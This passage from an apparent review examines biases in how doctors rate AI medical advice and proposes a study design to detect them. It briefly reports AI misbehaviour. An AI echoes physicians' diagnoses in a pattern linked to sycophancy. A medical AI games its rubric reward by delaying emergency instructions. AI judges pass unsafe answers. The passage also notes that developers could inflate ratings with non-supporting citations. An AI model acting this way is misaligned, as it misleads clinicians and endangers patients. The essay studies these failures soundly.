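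The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had access to the physician's answers, and in 3% when it did not. The next steps overlapped fully in 52% of cases with access and 24% without. Everett and colleagues compare this pattern to anchoring and link it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

The researchers ran this analysis after the trial, and the sample covered only two of the six patient cases, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But a difference between 14 cases and one is too large to attribute to chance. Repeating the physician's diagnoses isn't necessarily harmful, because the AI listed five, which left room for the physician's three and two of its own.

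An echo makes agreement less informative. In the earlier example of a doctor and an AI who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the AI is right in 94% of the cases where they agree. Now suppose it copies the doctor's answer 45% of the time and answers independently otherwise. The figure falls to

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.8 + 0.55 \times 0.64}{0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.68} \approx 86\%.$$

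If it always copied her, agreement would tell her nothing, and the figure would be the 80% she started with.

A doctor who stops checking because the AI agrees with her may therefore be relying on her own opinion. The same could happen in a rating study if raters mention the treatment they have in mind when they question the AI. They would then partly be rating their own plan, and they might never see an unconventional alternative. Asking raters for their own plan first is a sensible precaution only if the AI isn't given that plan.

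### Citations as a reason to stop

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how citations affect doctors' use of AI answers. They built an AI that searches guidelines and a textbook to answer multiple-choice dermatology questions, and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. For each question, they first chose an answer without the AI, then saw the AI's answer and citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

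Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. To see how well they chose between their own answer and the AI's, Chanda and colleagues used two measures:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she adopted its answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

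A perfect judge would score 100% on both measures. A physician who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always rejected its recommendations would get the opposite scores. The physicians in the study scored about 64% on each, but their scores differed greatly depending on whether they thought at least one citation supported the AI.

| Case | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
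|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The cited passages may have been about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. The AI also highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage regardless of which answer it had chosen, which may have made the passages look more relevant than they were.

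The study does not prove that the citations caused the change. Supporting citations were not assigned at random, and the physicians judged them after seeing the AI's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, in which case her change of mind would explain her judgement of the citation. The lower row of the table also rests on only 48 decisions.

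It was also reasonable to take support as a good sign. In the cases in the table where physicians saw a supporting citation, the AI was right in 121 of 144 (84%). Where they saw none, it was still right in 50 of 75 (67%). Measured by the number of mistakes, the physicians relied on this AI too little. Across all 219 cases, they failed to adopt correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer 17 times. Always following the AI would have produced 171 correct answers instead of 141.

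That is less reassuring when doctors are rating the AI. A rating study depends on them to catch wrong answers, and here they usually missed those that seemed to have a source. Developers could raise their AI's scores by adding citations that are on topic but don't support its answers.

These results show over-reliance, but they do not show that the physicians stopped reading. The physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and the software did not let them continue until they had judged every citation. They could still have skimmed the cited passages. The researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, which allows 75 to 113 seconds for each question, including up to five cited passages.

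### What doctors look at

Rosbach and colleagues came closest to testing premature closure. Pathologists in their study relied slightly more on the AI when they had only ten seconds per image. This shows what can happen when a time limit cuts the examination short, but not that doctors with enough time would choose to stop early. Studies by Qazi and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues, which planted errors in the AI's advice, show that wrong advice lowers doctors' accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't measure how much of the case they considered. In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians kept trusting an AI's labels despite contrary results from their own patients, which suggests that doctors can over-rely on an AI even after seeing the evidence against it.

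Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record where nineteen intensive care physicians looked in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient. The physicians chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommendation on a screen with four kinds of explanation, and then confirmed or changed their doses. Some of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

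The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. This suggests that they did not dismiss strange advice at a glance. But nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a study. The physicians may have noticed that something was wrong without looking for the AI's reasons.

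For an unconventional plan, that could mean doctors spend longer looking at the unfamiliar drug than at the trial supporting it. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because its strange recommendations were unsafe, and doctors who already knew a dose was dangerous didn't need an explanation. No comparable experiment seems to have tracked doctors' eyes while they rated a good but unfamiliar plan.

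Asking the doctors would not be an adequate substitute, because in the same study their ratings of how useful they found each kind of explanation did not correlate with how often they had looked at it.

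## Rating studies that can detect bias

A doctor could give an unconventional AI plan a low score because the plan is faulty, because it departs from her habits, because she distrusts AI, or because she finds an unfamiliar treatment hard to judge. Sengupta and Panda's experiment could not separate these causes. Researchers could separate them by independently varying whether a plan is conventional, whether it is correct, and whether it came from an AI or a doctor. It would be harder to establish which unconventional plans are correct without relying on people who share the raters' habits.

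### How to build the study

Suppose researchers recruit doctors from two groups of hospitals. For a lung nodule, one group always starts with a biopsy and the other always starts with a PET scan. The study has three steps:

1. Each doctor reads a case, writes her own plan, and records how confident she is and what most of her colleagues would do.
2. She scores someone else's plan for the same case from 0 to 10, separately for efficacy, safety and feasibility at her hospital.
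3. She reads the reasons for that plan, including any trial evidence, and scores it again.

Each plan a doctor scores is usual or unconventional at her hospital, correct or flawed when judged against a reference standard, and labelled as the work of an AI or a human. The researchers assign these eight combinations at random. A flaw might be a dose too low to work. Flaws should be equally serious in usual and unconventional plans.

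If the study includes both groups of hospitals, each treatment is usual for half of the doctors and unconventional for the other half. A difference in ratings between usual and unconventional plans therefore can't be due to one treatment being better. To avoid lying about who wrote a plan, the researchers could use plans that a doctor and an AI had each proposed independently, so that either label would be true.

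The researchers should also tell the doctors that half of the plans are flawed, and that this share is the same for usual and unconventional plans and for both labels. Otherwise, a doctor who expects more mistakes in AI plans or unconventional ones could reasonably score them lower.

Separate scores keep a low rating caused by a drug shortage from being mistaken for a medical objection. They also show when a plan is safe only because it recommends little. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), an eight-member panel checked 50 blinded answers about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. OpenEvidence, the tool that doctors preferred in the study by Feng and colleagues, received five of the nine severe safety flags, and Gemini 2.5 Pro received none. The researchers caution that a model can avoid such flags by giving evasive,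 unhelpful answers.

### An example with invented numbers

The table shows invented average efficacy scores that the doctors gave before reading the reasons. In this example, the correct plans are all equally good and the flawed ones are all equally bad.

| Plan | Human label | AI label | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, correct | 7.5 | 7.3 | −0.2 |
| Unconventional, correct | 6.5 | 5.5 | −1.0 |
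| Usual, flawed | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Unconventional, flawed | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

Among correct plans, the AI label costs a usual plan 0.2 points and an unconventional one 1.0. The extra penalty for being both AI-labelled and unconventional is

$$(6.5 - 5.5) - (7.5 - 7.3) = 0.8.$$

If the two penalties simply added up, the AI-labelled unconventional plan would score 6.3 instead of 5.5.

Under the human label, correct unconventional plans also score a point lower than correct usual ones, but flawed unconventional plans score a point higher than flawed usual ones, so both kinds average 5.75. This suggests that the doctors don't have a status quo bias but are worse at telling good plans from bad ones when the plans are unconventional (a gap of 1.5 points, against 3.5 for usual plans). Doctors who can't tell whether an unfamiliar plan is good would likely give it a middling score, which is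 too low if the plan is correct and too high if it is flawed.

If the flawed unconventional plans had scored 3.0 under the human label, the unconventional average would have been 4.75. The doctors would then have distinguished correct unconventional plans from flawed ones as well as they do with usual plans, but rated all the unconventional ones a point lower. A study with only correct plans would report the same 7.5 and 6.5 in both situations.

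Under the AI label, the average rating falls from 5.55 for usual plans to 4.75 for unconventional ones. That 0.8-point drop is a bias if the doctors believed what the researchers told them about the flaws. If they still thought AI made more mistakes, some of the drop could be reasonable, because the source of advice matters more to a reader who is unsure about its content. The researchers should ask the doctors at the end how often they think each source was right.

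If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the study would need about 570 scores, such as 71 doctors scoring eight plans each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.8-point extra penalty. Detecting a 0.4-point extra penalty would take four times as many. The scores should also cover dozens of different plans, since one odd plan can distort an average however many doctors score it.

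### Which biases it can detect

The AI label tests for algorithm aversion, which is not one of the five biases. The table shows what the study could reveal about those five.

| Bias | Sign of the bias | Can the study detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Doctors give a trial too little weight only when it contradicts the plan they wrote | Yes, if the trials support and contradict their plans equally often |
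| Status quo bias | The same plans score lower on average where they are unconventional | Yes, after allowing for each doctor's own plan |
| Survivorship bias | Doctors overrate usual care because they overlook missing patients | No, because the study doesn't vary which patients' results they see |
| Framing | Equivalent wordings get different scores | Only with wording as a fourth variable, which makes 16 combinations |
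| Premature closure | A decisive fact changes the score less when it comes late in the plan | Only if the researchers vary where the fact appears |

Ratings from doctors whose own plan differs from their hospital's routine are especially useful for distinguishing confirmation bias from status quo bias. Confirmation bias would make these doctors favour plans like their own, while status quo bias would make them favour the routine. For most other doctors, both biases favour the same plan.

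Writing a plan first might itself make doctors more attached to it. To check this, the researchers could randomly assign half the doctors to score plans without writing their own.

### What counts as a correct plan?

Older medical software was easier to check. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients. The records included deaths and complications, so its developers could compare every prediction with what happened. For an AI that read retinal photographs, the standard was the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists. Open-ended medical questions have no single correct answer to compare an AI's response with.

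Patient outcomes matter most, but they are a noisy way to judge a treatment plan. Suppose one plan works for 60% of patients and another for 50%. If a patient receives one of them at random and recovers, the chance that it was the better plan rises from 50% to only 55%. A study would need nearly 400 patients on each plan to distinguish the two reliably.

Randomised trials provide those numbers, and they are the best standard for judging which of two treatments works better for a typical patient. They are less helpful for a patient with three other illnesses whom the trial would have excluded, and many unconventional plans have no trial.

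Doctors could score the treatments in a trial that has finished but not yet reported its results. Nobody could know the results in advance, and they would not depend on any panel's opinion. These trials would still leave out the strangest treatment plans, because researchers rarely test treatments that most doctors consider hopeless.

Guidelines are a poor standard for detecting bias in doctors' ratings. In *Performance of large language models in urological decision support* (2026), two urologists scored AI answers to 105 questions about urinary stones as 0, 1 or 2 for compliance with European guidelines. This is a fair test of compliance, but if usual practice follows the guidelines, no plan can be both unconventional and correct by this standard, and the proposed study would lose half of its comparisons.

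Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, propose auditing recorded consultations with AI. They argue that departing from a guideline is not the same as giving substandard care, because a departure can be justified in the patient's interest. They would judge each decision by the guideline in force on that date and let reviewers answer "indeterminate" when the record is inconclusive, and both rules would also suit a rating study.

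### When the experts disagree

That leaves panels of experts, who can consider the individual patient but often disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe how members of Misrai's team audited 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and judged which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, which by the usual convention means a kappa of 0.40 or less. The AI auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgement served as the standard. For example, if one urologist accepted 60 of 100 flags and another accepted 30, the auditor's accuracy would be 60% by the first urologist's judgement and 30% by the second's.

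Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong, so Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest deciding in advance, for each criterion, whether a disagreement counts as an error. If raters disagree about whether a note includes an instruction to seek emergency care, someone has made a factual error, and the panel should resolve it. Whether the note is complete enough is partly a matter of opinion, so researchers should report the range of views. In a treatment plan, a drug interaction would be a matter of fact, while the choice between a scan and a biopsy might be a matter of opinion.

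A low kappa can also exaggerate disagreement. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.34 on one set of simple questions, although the two raters gave the same answer 75% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the answers were "False", so the raters would often have agreed by chance.

The same study classified the disagreements in its main group of records. The two answers were interchangeable in 39.2% of the adjudicated cases, and the difference was clinically insignificant in 36.4% and clinically significant in only 8.4%. The questions were about what patients' records contained, and disagreements about treatment might be clinically significant more often.

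Adjudication can't correct a mistake that all the experts share, and researchers usually adjudicate only the disagreements. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of agreements as well. This matters most for unconventional plans. Suppose 20 of them are correct, but the panel finds eight so unfamiliar that it classifies them as flawed. Only the 12 that even sceptical doctors accept would still be classified as correct. Raters' low scores for the other eight would count as good judgement, so the study would understate their bias.

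A better panel would include doctors from places where each disputed plan is routine. They might favour the treatment they are used to, but their biases would differ from one another.

Experts who see only part of a case may also prefer a plausible answer to the right one. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave three doctors brief lists of patients' complaints, each with a diagnosis and an explanation by a language model. All three agreed more often with diagnoses from an AI than with those from the patients' own doctors, though for one of the three the difference could be due to chance. The researchers think the patients' doctors probably had information missing from the complaints, whereas the AI had only the complaints. A panel should therefore see everything the treating doctor saw.

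### Is the plan correct or just convincing?

Bokov and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate persuasiveness and clinical correctness separately, because a plausible wrong answer can mislead a doctor. Their scoring rules partly do this. For instance, if a treatment plan relied on an invented fact, the management score could not exceed 1 out of 3, however coherent the reasoning was. But the rules have no criterion for persuasiveness itself, and the highest score requires an answer to be "clinically convincing", so a physician could still give marks for persuasion.

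The proposed study would measure persuasiveness by how much the reasons change a score. Umerenkov and colleagues made a similar comparison with an older model, GPT-3.5. Three doctors judged over 470 diagnoses both with and without an explanation. In 125 judgements a doctor accepted the diagnosis only with the explanation, and in 35 a doctor accepted it only without the explanation. Yet at least one doctor found a fault in 30% of the explanations for diagnoses that all three accepted.

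All three doctors judged the diagnoses with explanations first and those without explanations later, so they may have become stricter over time. The experiment also doesn't show whether the explanations did harm. The diagnoses came from the patients' own doctors and many were presumably right, in which case agreeing with them more often was an improvement.

Including flawed plans would show whether the reasons help doctors tell correct plans from flawed ones. Suppose the reasons raise the score of a correct unconventional plan from 5.5 to 7.0. If a flawed plan stays at 4.0, the reasons have been useful. If it rises from 4.0 to 5.5, the reasons have only made both plans more convincing. This harmful result is a real possibility, because in the citation study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians usually abandoned their own correct answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one.

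Doctors' ratings from before and after they read the AI's reasoning are both worth keeping. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an AI flagged facts missing from clinical notes and rated some of them critical. A clinician agreed with one of ten critical flags at first, and with six after reading the AI's reasoning. Where the two still disagreed, the AI had graded routine content one level higher than the clinician did. The researchers attribute the change to context that the clinician had missed in a quick first pass. Deference to the AI could also explain some of it, but ten flags and one clinician are too few to tell.

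### Do the usual remedies work?

Blinding removes the effect of the label only if doctors can't guess who wrote the plan. In the invented example, a doctor who assumes that any unfamiliar plan came from an AI would still give the correct plan 5.5 instead of 6.5. After the scoring, researchers should ask doctors to guess who wrote each plan. Blinding also doesn't reduce status quo bias. Raters should not see one another's scores or an AI's verdict. Misrai and colleagues warn that reviewers may anchor on a machine's flags.

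Rewriting recommendations in a common format hides some clues to authorship, but it can also remove important conditions and doubts. In the proposed study, the same text appears under both labels, so any damage from rewriting can't produce a label effect. Rewriting could still make an unconventional plan look worse, for example by deleting the sentence that explains when not to use it.

Detailed rubrics are supposed to make raters more consistent. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), two people coded whether AI answers advised against particular mental health treatments. Their agreement rose from 0.77 in the first round to 0.84 in the second (1 is perfect), after the researchers had clarified the rules. But the clarification mainly concerned the line between neutral and favourable answers, which both count as "not advised against", so it can hardly have caused much of the improvement. The second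 round also used different answers, which may have been easier to code.

Agreement in the second round was only 0.61 when the coders chose among four categories. A coarse scale therefore makes raters look more reliable, but a bias of half a point can go undetected when raters only accept or reject.

Rubrics can also leave out what matters. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that people who write rubrics tend to include only what raters can label reliably. They also describe a medical AI that learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, because its reward was the sum of its rubric points and it could make up for lost points by giving extra advice. For unconventional plans, a rubric that gives points for meeting the patient's needs is fairer than one that rewards naming the usual drug.

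Larger panels reduce noise, but they don't remove a bias that all the raters share. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the reliability of the overall score rose from 0.57 for one rater to 0.73 for the average of two. With ten raters it would be about 0.93, but any shared bias would still be there.

Replacing the doctors with an AI judge would replace their biases with others, including a tendency to favour its own answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a system for children's care in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when asked to pass or fail each answer, the same judges passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study they cite, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from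 9.3% to 79.0%. Researchers could measure an AI judge's biases in the same way as the doctors', by giving it the same eight kinds of plan.

### Can training remove the bias?

Training to reduce cognitive bias has had modest and inconsistent results, and most of the evidence comes from people who are not practising doctors. Ludolph and Schulz (2018), in *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making*, reviewed 87 studies of attempts to reduce bias in health decisions. Sixty of the attempts (69%) were at least partly successful, but only 13 involved health professionals.

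Garrubba, Joseph and Melder (2019), in *Best practice to identify and prevent cognitive bias in clinical decision-making*, break down those results by method. Changes to how people received information, such as adding a graph to the statistics, worked at least partly in 29 of 33 studies. Attempts to improve people's thinking worked in 18 of 36. The two kinds of study often targeted different biases, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that putting absolute death rates in every AI plan may reduce framing effects more than teaching raters about framing.

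Garrubba and colleagues also describe a review of 44 studies by Prakash and others. Most of the studies involved only medical students. Diagnosis clearly improved only with reflection, in which people re-examine their first diagnosis and sometimes work through the alternatives step by step. Checklists and workshops on bias had no clear effect.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* tested the mnemonic SLOW, which prompts doctors and students to ask, for instance, what would follow if the opposite were true. The mnemonic had no measurable effect on bias, but the trial had only 78 of the 300 participants it needed, so it could easily have missed a benefit.

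Tung and Melchiorre (2022), in *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis*, found 17 studies. Eight reported better diagnostic accuracy, five reported no improvement, and four measured something else, such as knowledge of biases. Only 30 of the 1,530 participants were fully qualified attending physicians. None of the studies examined decisions in a real clinic or followed participants long term.

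Individual methods of reducing bias have given conflicting results. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* (Thompson, Bujalka and colleagues, 2023) includes two Malaysian studies of a checklist called TWED. In one, 21 medical students who learned the checklist averaged 18.5 marks on a set of cases, compared with 12.5 for 19 who did not. In the other, a study of premature closure with 88 students, the median scores were almost the same (18.65 and 18.15 out of 30). According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, training in similar strategies reduced diagnostic errors among mental health professionals in one trial but not among medical students in another study.

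Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 randomised trials on students in general, with 10,941 participants, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. The average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39), which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, and it is uncertain whether the benefit carries over to decisions outside the classroom.

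The right training may also depend on the bias. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* suggests that delaying the final decision or starting from a different point may be enough to reduce anchoring. Reducing confirmation bias often takes more effort, such as looking for evidence against one's own view. A hospital that doesn't know which bias its raters have could easily choose the wrong training.

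None of these reviews tested whether training improves doctors' ratings of AI plans. Training could also make doctors overcorrect. After learning about status quo bias, they might raise their scores for every unconventional plan, including the dangerous ones. In the invented example, adding 0.8 points to all AI-labelled unconventional plans would remove the extra penalty, but the doctors would be no better at telling correct plans from flawed ones. Adding two points would create a bias in the opposite direction. To test the effects of training, researchers could train a random half of the doctors before scoring begins, then compare the two halves on their average scores and on the gap between their scores for correct and flawed plans.
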